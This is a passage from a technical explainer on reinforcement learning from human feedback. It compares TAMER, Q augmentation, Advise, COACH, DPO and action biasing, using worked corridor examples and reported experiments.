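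The people in that experiment had trained agents that maximized only immediate feedback, and they might have trained an agent differently if it also took future feedback into account. In the second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained a simulated robot that used one of five discount factors. The robot had to find water in a 30-cell grid, where the shortest route took 19 moves. It had the layout and recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per move, so slow learning couldn't explain a failure.

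The share of robots that reached the water five times within 300 moves fell steadily as γ rose. Although each group had only seven to ten people, the differences between γ = 0 and both 0.9 and 1 were statistically significant, while the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. Of the 42 feedback models, 35 contained at least one loop in which praise outweighed criticism.

Trainers tried to adapt. All of them gave more praise than punishment when the discount factor γ was 0, but most gave more punishment when it was 0.99 or 1. One person whose robot used a γ of 0.9 reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Half of the people who gave mostly punishment still created a rewarding loop, so harsher feedback was not a reliable solution.

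### Why it helps if the task never ends

In these experiments, reaching the goal cut the agent off from further praise. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by making the task a continuing one, with no end. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start, and the learning algorithm treated this as another move.

Suppose the corridor agent likewise returns to cell 1 when it reaches the goal, and the trainer still praises every move Right. With γ at 0.9, always going Right is now worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while shuttling is still worth 5.26. More generally, adding the same amount to every reward can't change the best policy in a continuing task, because the agent receives the extra amount forever under every policy.

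This protects the agent from overly generous praise but not from uneven praise. If the trainer praises only Right in cell 2, an agent that keeps completing the full circuit earns praise every third move, which is worth 3.69 from cell 2. Shuttling earns praise every second move and is still worth more, at 5.26.

In the continuing version of the grid experiment, which had 107 participants, success rates were similar for every discount factor below 1. Knox and Stone describe the group with a discount factor of 0.99 as the first successful case of an agent learning from live human reward while looking far ahead.

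They then tested whether robots that looked ahead had learned more than a route. They started each successfully trained robot from ten cells off the usual path. With γ at 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from all ten, and robots with lower discount factors did so less often. When the usual path was blocked near the water, nine of the 19 robots with γ at 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. A robot that has learned that the water is valuable can plan a new route when a move becomes impossible, but one that has learned only which moves earn praise has no basis for choosing another.

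In the first of these tests, robots with different discount factors may have visited different cells during training, which weakens the comparison. A larger limitation is that the robots could update the value of every cell, which is impossible in most real tasks. Knox and Stone also tried an algorithm that, like Q-learning, mostly updated states near the robot's current position. With γ at 0.99, these robots took an average of 272 moves to first reach the water, compared with 93 for robots that updated every cell. Knox and Stone suspect that praise raised the values of familiar cells while unvisited cells stayed at 0, so the robot kept returning to cells it had already visited.

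They advised using a discount factor near 0 in practical systems and studying far-sighted learning in continuing tasks. This supports TAMER's design, although the evidence comes from two small tasks. Agents did better when they didn't add up people's clicks over a long future, but this doesn't show that the clicks are accurate estimates of value.

### Adding H to values learned from the environment

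Feedback from people is quick to learn from but contains mistakes. Environment reward, where it exists, defines the task correctly but may take a very long time to teach anything. An agent can use both by learning Q from the environment and adding the trainer's predicted judgment:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βH(s, a)

The weight β is needed because H predicts clicks while Q measures environment reward, and the two have different scales. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, call this method *Q augmentation* when the agent uses Q′ both to choose actions and to update its estimates. If the agent uses Q′ only to choose actions, the method is *action biasing*, which belongs to the action-selection channel.

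At first sight, Q augmentation looks as if it would distort the agent's values permanently. To see why it doesn't, we can write out the temporal-difference error, where a′ is the next action:

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) + βH(s′, a′)] − [Q(s, a) + βH(s, a)]

Moving the H terms together gives

r + β[γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)] + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first bracket has the form of a potential-based reward for states and actions, with βH as the potential. Q augmentation is therefore equivalent to Wiewiora and colleagues' look-ahead advice under two conditions that Knox and Stone give. The task must have a finite number of states and actions, and the agent's choices must depend only on differences between action values, as they do with ε-greedy and softmax.

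Suppose the trainer wrongly praises Left in cell 2 of the corridor, so that H(2, Left) is 1 and all other predictions are 0. With β at 1, the agent prefers Left at first. Given enough experience of both moves, the learned value Q(2, Left) settles at 0.729 − 1 = −0.271, which cancels the trainer's mistake, and Q(2, Right) settles at 0.9. Adding H back gives the correct values, 0.729 and 0.9, so the agent goes Right.

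This cancellation requires that H has stopped changing and that Q can represent the necessary correction in every state. A table can always represent it, but a neural network or other approximation may not, because correcting its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others.

### Feedback as a starting value

If feedback estimates Q, an even simpler approach is to copy it into Q before learning begins. Wiewiora showed that shaping with potentials is equivalent to using them as starting values, which suggests that this should work just like Q augmentation with a fixed H when Q is stored in a table. The results can differ when the agent uses function approximation.

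Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried both methods in mountain car. For the first, they trained the value function to match a multiple of H on 100,000 random state-action pairs before normal learning began. This helped only a little, and adding H throughout learning worked better. They suggest that their learning settings, tuned for the usual starting values, may have been wrong for the new ones.

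The level of the other starting values also matters. Each move in mountain car gives a reward of −1, so a starting value of 0 is optimistic, and experience can only lower it. An agent that follows the trainer's advice therefore lowers its estimates for the recommended actions first, while the actions it hasn't tried keep their high starting values. In the corridor, suppose every estimate starts at 2 and the trainer steers the agent Right in cell 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update lowers Q(2, Right) to 1.9 but leaves Q(2, Left) at 2, so the recommended move now has the lower estimate. Almost all the methods that Knox and Stone tested for combining H with Q worked better when the values started at about −120. They chose this figure because a good policy could reach the goal from any state in roughly 120 moves or fewer.

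Demonstrations can provide starting values too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues convert them into a potential that is high when the agent considers an action the demonstrator took in a similar state. A single demonstrated action can then influence the agent in similar states, but the agent can still learn that the demonstrator was wrong.

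Taylor, Suay and Chernova (2011) introduced Human-Agent Transfer in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability*. The method first summarises demonstrations as a set of rules for choosing actions. One way to use the rules is to add a constant bonus to the value of whichever action they recommend. In *Using Human Demonstrations to Improve Reinforcement Learning*, Taylor, Suay and Chernova found that transferring demonstrations in this general way and then continuing with reinforcement learning improved both learning speed and performance in simulated robot soccer.

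A constant bonus is crude because a wrong action loses more value in some states than in others. In the corridor, Right is better than Left by 0.081 in cell 1, 0.171 in cell 2 and 0.19 in cell 3. If the rules wrongly favored Left everywhere, adding a bonus of 0.1 to Left's correct value would make the agent choose Left in cell 1 but not in the other two cells.

### When does a mistake wash out?

Such an error lasts if learning can't correct or offset it. A wrong starting value is part of Q, so each update can move it towards the true value. When a bonus enters both the choices and the updates, Q learns to offset it under the conditions for Q augmentation. A permanent bonus that enters only the choice of action is never offset. Even if Q becomes perfectly accurate, the agent will still choose Left in cell 2 if the bonus for Left is greater than 0.171. To avoid this, the bonus has to shrink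 over time or with repeated visits to a state. Knox and Stone required this fading in their methods in 2010, although the version of Q augmentation they tested kept a constant weight.

Even a wrong starting value can mislead an agent forever if the agent doesn't explore. Suppose Q(2, Left) starts at 1 and every other estimate at 0. An agent in cell 2 that always takes the highest-valued action goes Left, and the estimate for that move falls to 0.5. Once the agent moves Right from cell 1, the estimate for that move takes on some of the false value, and the agent starts shuttling between cells 1 and 2. Both estimates shrink towards 0 but never reach it. Q(2, Right) is still 0 because the agent has never tried that move, so it keeps choosing Left. Occasional random moves would eventually take the agent to the goal, where the real reward would start to correct its estimates.

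Like potential-based shaping, starting values and Q augmentation can't give the agent a lasting preference, such as avoiding the carpet, that the environment reward doesn't support. TAMER can, because it has no environment reward to override the trainer's feedback, but this also means it has no other signal to correct the trainer's mistakes.

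## How can feedback change the policy directly?

Feedback can also change the policy directly, without first being turned into a reward or an estimate of value. Praise for a later move then doesn't raise the score of an earlier one, so the agent gains nothing by going back to collect more praise. Advise, the simplest such method, treats a click as a label that may be wrong, while COACH treats it as an estimate of the move's advantage. Direct preference optimisation, which developers use to train language models, learns from comparisons.

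### Advise: counting labels

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) designed the Advise algorithm for a trainer who says "right" or "wrong" after some of the agent's moves. They assume the trainer knows the best move but gives the correct label only with probability C, the consistency of the feedback.

If a move is the best one, "right" has probability C and "wrong" has probability 1 − C. If it isn't, the two probabilities swap. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the move is best:

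P(best) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

Here Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, since one of each cancels out. This formula judges every move separately, so several moves in a state could all be best. In their experiments Griffith and colleagues made the stronger assumption that only one is. A "right" for one move then counts against all the others, and the feedback policy becomes

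π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^S(a)

where S(a) is the sum of Δ over the other actions in that state, and ∝ means that the system rescales the results to add up to 1.

The agent also learns from the environment reward, using Bayesian Q-learning. This method stores a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. By drawing a value from each range many times and counting how often each action comes out on top, the agent gets a probability that the action is best. These probabilities form its own policy, π_R. Advise multiplies the two policies together:

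π ∝ π_R × π_F

In cell 2 of the corridor, with C at 0.8, one feedback signal of "right" after the move Right gives Right a weight of 0.8 and Left a weight of 0.2. If the agent's own policy chooses Right with probability 0.4 and Left with probability 0.6, multiplying these probabilities by the weights gives 0.32 for Right and 0.12 for Left. The combined policy therefore chooses Right with probability 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73.

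| Labels for Right in cell 2 | Feedback policy's probability of Right | Combined with an agent at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One "right" | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Three "right" | 0.985 | 0.98 |
| Three "right", one "wrong" | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| One "wrong" | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The labels don't change the Q-values. Enough experience can outweigh the labels, because the agent's own policy can become arbitrarily certain, while a finite number of labels never gives complete certainty unless C is 1. A few labels will keep the agent off the carpet if another route is equally quick, but if the carpet route is quicker, the agent will eventually take it anyway.

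### What if the labels break the assumptions?

A trainer may consider two actions equally good. If three actions are available and two of them have each received one "right" label, the formula gives those two a probability of 0.44 each and the third 0.11. The labels partly cancel, but both good actions remain more likely than the third. Griffith and colleagues never tested this case, because they subtracted 10 from the reward of any extra best action so that only one remained.

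Nobody knows C in advance for a real person. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong guesses in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated trainer who labelled half the moves and was right 80 per cent of the time. When the agent assumed a C of 0.55, it learned little faster than an agent without feedback, but assuming a C of 1 sped up learning. This was partly luck, since at C = 1 a single mistaken "wrong" gives the best move a probability of zero, and only more labels, not environment reward, can restore it. The mistake therefore matters most when feedback is rare. Griffith and colleagues advise guessing slightly too high.

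The most dangerous assumption is that errors are independent. Ten identical labels at C = 0.8 give odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, that the labels are right. Those odds are reasonable if each label could go wrong independently, but not if the trainer misunderstands the task or means something else by "good". Many people in Ho and colleagues' experiments praised almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and Advise would count each repetition of that praise as new evidence.

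In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with *Policy Shaping*, a reviewer raised a related worry that labels can go out of date during training. To teach a rat to pull a chain, for example, a trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, then only for pulling it. By the end, the labels for approaching would no longer apply. Griffith and colleagues replied that such labels guide exploration while the agent learns each action's actual value from the environment reward, an answer that holds only when there is an environment reward.

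Another reviewer objected that Advise does convert feedback into values, because it counts labels and calculates with the count. Griffith and colleagues answered that the count produces only a probability of choosing an action and never mixes with the rewards or values inside the learning algorithm. A little algebra shows what each side had right. After rescaling, the feedback policy is the same as

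π_F(a) ∝ exp[ Δ(a) × log(C / (1 − C)) ]

This is a softmax policy in which every "right" adds a fixed amount to an action's score, 1.39 when C is 0.8. If the agent's own policy is a softmax over Q-values, multiplying the two policies gives a softmax over Q + 1.39Δ. Action biasing does much the same by adding βH to the Q-values when choosing an action, and Griffith and colleagues told the reviewers that Advise was closest in principle to methods of that kind. Each action does get a number, as the reviewer said, but it comes from C rather than from a hand-tuned conversion between praise and reward. It also grows with each new label, whereas H levels off at the size of a typical click.

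The same reviewer objected that multiplication gives both policies equal weight even if one is unreliable. This objection is weaker, because an unreliable trainer produces a nearly flat feedback policy. At C = 0.55, one "right" raises the agent's probability of choosing the action from 0.4 to only 0.45.

### Labels when no state comes up twice

Counting works only if the trainer labels the same state repeatedly. A robot with a camera or continuous joint angles almost never encounters exactly the same state twice, so Δ is 0 nearly everywhere and the feedback policy is uniform there. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that predicts y, the probability that an action is good in a given state.

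Wei and colleagues built C, the probability that the trainer's label is correct, into the training. If y is the network's predicted probability that a move is right, the label "right" has a probability of Cy + (1 − C)(1 − y), and training raises this probability. When y is 0.99 and C is 0.8, a contradictory "wrong" still has a probability of 0.21. Standard training would give it 0.01 and make a large correction to fit what may be the trainer's mistake. Wei and colleagues also moved the predictions towards 0.5 as training went on, so that the network's mistakes would not influence the agent permanently.

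The method was tested on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target, with a trained agent giving the feedback in place of a human. Averaged over 100 random settings of the algorithm, perfect labels raised the total reward collected during training by 16 per cent compared with an agent that received no feedback. With 75 or 60 per cent of the labels correct, the difference was not statistically significant. The best of ten settings did give a clear gain at 75 per cent, but finding that setting takes repeated training runs, which a human trainer would rarely tolerate.

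### COACH: the trainer as critic

In the dog-training experiment, people's feedback on the same step varied with the dog's earlier behaviour, whereas labels don't depend on what the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback that varies in this way.

COACH starts from the standard policy-gradient result. If θ stands for the stored preferences that determine the policy, the direction in which to change θ to raise the expected return fastest is the average, over the states and actions the agent encounters, of

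Q(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)

The symbol ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. In any one state, the average of this direction over the agent's own choices is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and making one action more likely makes others less so. We can therefore subtract V(s) from Q(s, a) without changing the overall average, which leaves

A(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)

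where A is the advantage. An actor–critic method estimates A from the environment reward. COACH uses the trainer's feedback f in its place:

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

In cell 2, the preferences for Left and Right both start at 0, so a softmax policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The gradient for the chosen action is 1 minus its probability, and the gradient for the other action is the negative of its probability. If the agent chooses Right and receives feedback of +1, a step size α of 0.5 raises Right's preference by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lowers Left's by 0.25. The probability of Right becomes 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. Two more clicks for Right raise it to 0.71 and then 0.76, in smaller and smaller steps.

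The first click shortens the agent's average walk from cell 1 to the goal from 12 moves to about 9.6. Further praise for the same move can reduce the average only to 6, because the agent is still equally likely to go Left or Right in cells 1 and 3. Even if the trainer praises Right in cell 2 every time the agent returns there, the agent becomes no more likely to go Left in cell 3.

### What does convergence demand of the trainer?

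MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback for an action satisfies

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be anything that doesn't depend on the action. The advantage fits this condition, with v(s) = V(s), and so does the plain Q-value. A trainer who responds to every move and is generous by the same amount to every action in a state also satisfies it, so a general fondness for praise needn't mislead the agent.

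The rest of the condition is hard for people to meet. Q here is the return under the agent's current policy, so the trainer would have to "peer inside" the agent, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it, to know how it will behave from then on, but people can only judge this from what they have seen it do. Their feedback would also have to be the right size. The advantage of Right in cell 2 is only 0.14 even for a coin-flipping agent, but a click gives +1. With feedback of 0.14, the step above would have moved the policy only from 0.5 to 0.52. Even the sign can be wrong, as when people punished the "alright" dogs for repeating their usual detour. The convergence result is best read as describing the feedback that would suit COACH, and it offers no guarantee for ordinary users.

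With simulated trainers in an 8 by 5 grid, COACH learned well from feedback equal to the advantage and from feedback that only marked correct moves. It did poorly when the only signals were a reward at the goal and penalties for forbidden cells, because each signal changed only the move it followed. When MacGlashan and colleagues also applied each signal to earlier moves, COACH learned reasonable behaviour from those rewards and penalties too.

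### Five behaviours and one case of unlearning

The main demonstration used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, including standing still, while a trainer held a games controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The same settings served for five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
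- turning away from the ball when it was far and backing off when it was near
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking it. For the last one, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a single +4 feedback signal to reinforce the whole approach. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

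TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, and it kept forgetting earlier lessons. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a simple case to show why. They taught a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using rapid clicks that added up to a high score, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for doing so, it drove forward.

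Suppose H, TAMER's model of human feedback, predicts 5 for staying and 4 for moving forward. If the trainer then rewards staying with a single click of +1, correcting half the error lowers the prediction for staying to 3, and moving forward now has the higher score. A TAMER agent ignores the absence of feedback, but praise that is weaker than predicted can undo what it has learned. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

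This is good evidence of a flaw in TAMER, but weaker evidence that COACH works for ordinary people. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately gave the kind of feedback COACH is designed for, and the researchers had hand-built the image features around the two objects. The robot also used a variant of the update that changed an action's preference without scaling the change by the policy's gradient. Najar and Chetouani write the simplest form of this variant as w ← w + αf, where w is the preference, α is the step size and f is the feedback. In the corridor, with a step of 0.5, three clicks raise the probability of Right to 0.62, 0.73 and 0.82. Each click adds a fixed amount to the preference, as a label does in Advise, and a step of 0.5 is equivalent to assuming that the trainer is right 62 per cent of the time.

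### Deep COACH and the locked policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from screen images in Minecraft. In one task, the agent had to reach a gold block in the middle of a room. In the other, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge. A designer would have trouble writing a reward for the second task, because an agent that earned a reward at every corner could wait at one.

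Agents trained with the original COACH, which used a simpler linear policy, sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action whatever the trainer did. This can happen because the update scales with the gradient, which is only 0.001 for an action that a softmax policy chooses with probability 0.999, so punishment barely changes the policy. With the corridor's step size, it would take about a thousand punishments in a row to bring the probability back to 0.5.

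Deep COACH adds a term that keeps the policy close to uniform and then always takes the most probable action. If Right has a probability of 0.52 and Left 0.48, the agent goes Right every time, but one or two clicks of feedback can reverse the order. This makes the agent's behavior easy to read and quick to change. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that it also departs from the theory, which requires the agent to choose actions at random according to its policy.

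Deep COACH stores each feedback click with the actions that led up to it and learns from it repeatedly. The policy may have changed since the click, so the update multiplies each stored gradient by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for how often the agent now takes the action, but the feedback is still relative to the old policy. For example, if a trainer praised a mediocre action because it was an improvement at the time, the stored feedback stays positive even after the agent has found a better action.

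Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. As in *Deep TAMER*, the feedback only had to train the small final layers of the network. Late in the patrol task, updates from stored feedback sometimes sent the agent across the middle of the room, though it almost always recovered. The two trainers were again members of the research team. On the first task, they gave mostly negative feedback at the start and less feedback of any kind as the agent improved. This pattern suits COACH but differs from the generous praise Sophie's trainers gave.

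### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a language model on human comparisons in one step. DPO replaces the usual two stages of fitting a reward model and then maximising its score under a KL penalty.

They began with the policy that solves the second stage exactly:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp[ r(x, y) / β ] / Z(x)

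Here π_ref is again the starting policy, and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it covers every possible text. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. If w is the response the person chose, l is the other one, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), then

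P = σ( β log[ π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ] − β log[ π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ] )

The predicted probability P that a person prefers response w to response l can be written using only the policy and its fixed starting version. Training adjusts the policy to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. When a person chose w, training raises the probability of w relative to l by an amount proportional to 1 − P, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

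We can treat cell 2 as a one-move episode in which the trainer prefers Right to Left. If Right starts with a probability of 0.5, β is 1 and the step size is 0.5, one comparison under DPO raises that probability to 0.62, the same as one click under COACH. The methods give different results when opinions are mixed. If people prefer Right in three comparisons out of four, DPO stops changing the policy when P reaches 0.75. Right then has a probability of 0.75 if β is 1, or 0.9 if β is 0.5. With three "good" clicks for every "bad" one, COACH would keep raising the probability of Right towards 1.

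Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of forum posts above human-written ones in about 61 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent for summaries from PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. People comparing the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. In a task of writing positive film reviews, where the researchers knew the true reward, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Since both methods have the same objective, PPO must have optimised it less well.

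### What changes without a reward model?

DPO doesn't require training a separate reward model or generating responses during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this with making the process simpler and more stable, but the policy learns only from responses already in the data. In reinforcement learning, the policy can try new responses and the reward model scores them, though its scores may be wrong.

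DPO also controls only the gap between the two responses. If training lowers the chosen response from 10 per cent to 8 and the rejected one from 10 per cent to 2, P rises from 0.5 to 0.8 with β at 1, even though the policy now gives the chosen response less often. The other 10 percentage points go to responses outside the comparison. In *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject, Lambert shows that the chosen response's probability can fall in a real training run.

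A poor starting policy causes another problem. Suppose the corridor agent starts out going Left nine times in ten, with β still at 1. If people prefer Right in three comparisons out of four, DPO stops when Right reaches only 25 per cent, because P measures improvement over the starting policy. The two-stage method has the same optimum, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out for starting policies that strongly favour the rejected answer. Even when people always prefer Right, progress slows before the agent favours Right. When Right reaches 50 per cent, P is already 0.9, so each comparison has a fifth of its original effect.

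The derivation also assumes that the policy can give every response exactly the probability in the formula, which a real network can't always do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case where this assumption fails and DPO lowers the true reward, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. In the same case, the two-stage method would have raised the true reward, provided the reward model was accurate. What DPO learns depends on how often people compared each pair of responses, so collecting more comparisons of one kind can reverse it.

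### Where does DPO stand now?

DPO did not work well at first. According to Lambert, it needed surprisingly low learning rates, and researchers did not find the right settings and data until about autumn 2023. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular with groups that had struggled to run the two-stage method. Lambert now treats it as one of several interchangeable optimisers in a process with many rounds of feedback. However, the data and β fix how far a DPO policy ends up from its starting point, whereas a reinforcement learning run can adjust the penalty during training.

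Developers often combine direct preference optimization (DPO) with reinforcement learning. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) examines ten technical reports on leading image generators from April 2025 to April 2026 and finds that the developers have settled on DPO combined with GRPO for the final training stage. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt. Tülu 3, a family of open language models, went through supervised training on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could verify. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured one Tülu 3 model after each stage and found that its probabilities became steadily more concentrated, which made its false answers more confident. Both DPO and reinforcement learning contributed to the effect.

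## How can a person guide what the agent tries?

Feedback used for action selection affects only which actions the agent takes, and therefore which experience it collects. In such methods, Knox and Stone treat the human feedback model H as guidance, and the environment reward alone defines the best behaviour.

In the corridor, the trainer's praise for Right in cell 2 makes the agent go Right the next time it is in that cell, but it doesn't raise Q(2, Right). That estimate starts to rise only after the agent reaches the goal and the reward begins to spread back to earlier cells.

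### From narrowing the choice to taking the controls

The mildest form of guidance limits which actions the agent can choose from. Sophie's trainers did this by marking an object, and Sophie then considered only actions that involved it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that if the object is some distance away, the agent also needs a model of its environment to work out which actions lead there. Other systems remove any action that the trainer has labelled "bad" in the current state. Removing actions is mild only if many remain. In the corridor, removing one move leaves the agent only the other, and a trainer who mistakenly labelled Right "bad" in cell 3 would make the goal unreachable.

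*Action biasing* keeps every action available but tilts the choice. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + βH(s, a)

This is the same sum as in Q augmentation, but here the agent uses it only to choose an action and learns Q from the environment reward alone. Early in training, when all Q-values are 0, H determines the choice however small β is. Later, the agent can choose against the trainer's feedback if its Q-values differ by enough.

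In *control sharing*, the agent takes the action with the highest H with probability β, and otherwise chooses as it would without a trainer. The designer no longer has to decide how much reward a click is worth, which helps because the right amount depends on the task. In one set of experiments, Knox and Stone let β rise as high as 100 in mountain car and 200 in cart-pole for action biasing. For control sharing, the limits were 2 in mountain car and 1 in cart-pole, and any value above 1 meant always following H.

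However, control sharing ignores how much more the agent values a different move, and it interferes even where the trainer has expressed no preference. In cell 3, H is 0 for both moves. Action biasing adds 0 to each, so an agent that has learned to go Right still goes Right. With a β of 0.5, control sharing picks the move by H half the time, and if it breaks ties in favour of Left, those picks send the agent away from the goal. Knox and Stone also warn that switching abruptly between two policies can make the agent erratic, which makes it harder for the trainer to give clear feedback.

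A trainer can also name an action for the agent to carry out at once, with no need for H. If actions are continuous, like steering angles, the agent can blend the advice with its own choice. Najar and Chetouani describe a 2004 system by Rosenstein and colleagues that executed

a = k × (agent's action) + (1 − k) × (trainer's action)

With k at 0.5, if the agent steers 10 degrees left and the trainer asks for 30 degrees right, the result is a turn of 10 degrees right. Blending can be dangerous when the agent and trainer steer toward different sides of an obstacle, since the average may lead straight into it.

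An intervention leaves the agent no choice. The trainer decides when to block an action or take over the controls, sometimes for many steps. This suits physical robots, which can break something before the trainer finds out whether they will follow advice.

### How long does bad advice last?

Suppose again that the trainer has wrongly praised Left in cell 2, so that H(2, Left) is 1. Even with correct Q-values, an agent that uses action biasing chooses Left as long as β is above 0.171, the difference in value between the two moves.

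Knox and Stone shrink β by a fixed factor after each episode when the trainer has finished before reinforcement learning begins. If β starts at 1 and the factor is 0.98, β is 0.172 after 87 episodes and 0.169 after 88, when the agent switches to Right. Wrong praise misleads the agent for longer when the mistake is smaller. In cell 1, where going Left loses only 0.081, the same praise would mislead it for 125 episodes.

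Control sharing has no such threshold. After 88 episodes, the agent would still follow the bad advice on 17 per cent of its visits to cell 2, and this rate would fall below 1 per cent only after 228 episodes.

These figures assume that the agent has learned the correct Q-values in the meantime, which bad advice makes harder. As with a wrong starting value, an agent that never explores can move back and forth between cells 1 and 2 without finding the goal. Its Q-values then stay at 0, so any positive β keeps sending it Left. Like the weight in PIES, β shrinks only between episodes, so without a step limit the episode may never end and β may never shrink.

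Random exploration solves this, but slowly. Suppose the agent makes a random move one time in ten and already prefers Right in cells 1 and 3. With the bad advice, it needs 44 moves on average to get from cell 1 to the goal, compared with about 3 with good advice.

Shrinking β with every episode makes little sense if the trainer may return later. Knox and Stone therefore developed a version in which β depends on how recently the trainer taught the agent in similar situations. Each feature of a state and action has a trace between 0 and 1. The trace rises when the feature is active during training, by up to 0.2 per step in their experiments, and fades when training stops. β is the average trace of the currently active features multiplied by a maximum weight. In the corridor, two training steps with Right in cell 2 would give H 40 per cent of its full weight for that move, and no weight for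 moves the trainer had not seen.

One of the researchers tested this by training agents in mountain car and cart-pole, beginning either at the start or after 20 to 25 episodes of ordinary learning. Agents with a trainer tended to earn more reward than those without, but three runs per condition were too few to establish statistical significance.

### Does it matter who chose the action?

Q-learning can learn from an action no matter who chose it, because its update uses the value of the best action in the next state, regardless of what the agent or the trainer does there. Methods that can learn about one policy from behaviour produced by another are called *off-policy*.

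An *on-policy* method learns the value of the behaviour that produced the data. SARSA, for example, replaces the maximum in Q-learning with the value of a′, the action taken next, so that its temporal-difference error is

r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

If the trainer chooses a′, the estimate describes the agent and trainer working together. Suppose an agent flips a coin in every cell, but the trainer always steers it Right in cell 2. That cell is then worth 0.76, but it is worth only 0.52 to the agent alone. The agent will overrate any route where the trainer has helped it, and the error will show only when the trainer stops helping.

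Off-policy learning avoids this error, but it can't supply experience that the agent never had. Suppose the trainer steers the corridor agent Right at every step, and Q(2, Left) starts at 1. Q(2, Right) settles at its correct value of 0.9, but Q(2, Left) stays at 1 because the agent never tries that move. The agent therefore goes Left as soon as the trainer stops steering. With a learning rate of 0.5, two tries would have brought the estimate below 0.9. The risk is greater with neural networks, because they estimate the values of untried actions from those of similar ones, and taking the maximum then favours overestimates.

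Good guidance therefore has to let the agent make some mistakes of its own. For this reason, *CueLearner*, a system that steers robots with remarks like "more to the left", guides the agent only in every other episode.

### Where does policy end and exploration begin?

Researchers classify these methods differently. Knox and Stone say that action biasing and control sharing guide exploration, because these methods affect only the choice of action. Najar and Chetouani count both as policy shaping, because the agent keeps a model of the trainer and combines it with its own policy. They use the term *decision biasing* only for guidance and instructions that the agent follows immediately, without building such a model.

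Arzate Cruz and Igarashi define policy shaping differently, as action advice that directly updates the agent's behaviour. If "bad" only removes an action from the list, they class it under exploration because it biases the agent's selection. Yet their summary table lists two methods that learn from such criticism under policy, one of which uses the same games and learning algorithm as Advise.

How long the advice affects the agent depends on β. If β fades to 0, the agent ends up with only what it learned from experience. The advice then can't do lasting damage, provided the agent explores enough, but it can't create a lasting preference either. If β stays fixed, H effectively becomes part of the policy. With β at 0.3 and H at −1 for stepping onto the carpet, a robot will permanently avoid the carpet wherever the detour reduces expected reward by less than 0.3. Both cases use the same formula,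 so a designer can't tell from its name which result to expect.

The labels also affect how we read experiments. Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing and control sharing. In Najar and Chetouani's scheme, all three methods are kinds of policy shaping, but in Knox and Stone's terms, two of them guide exploration.

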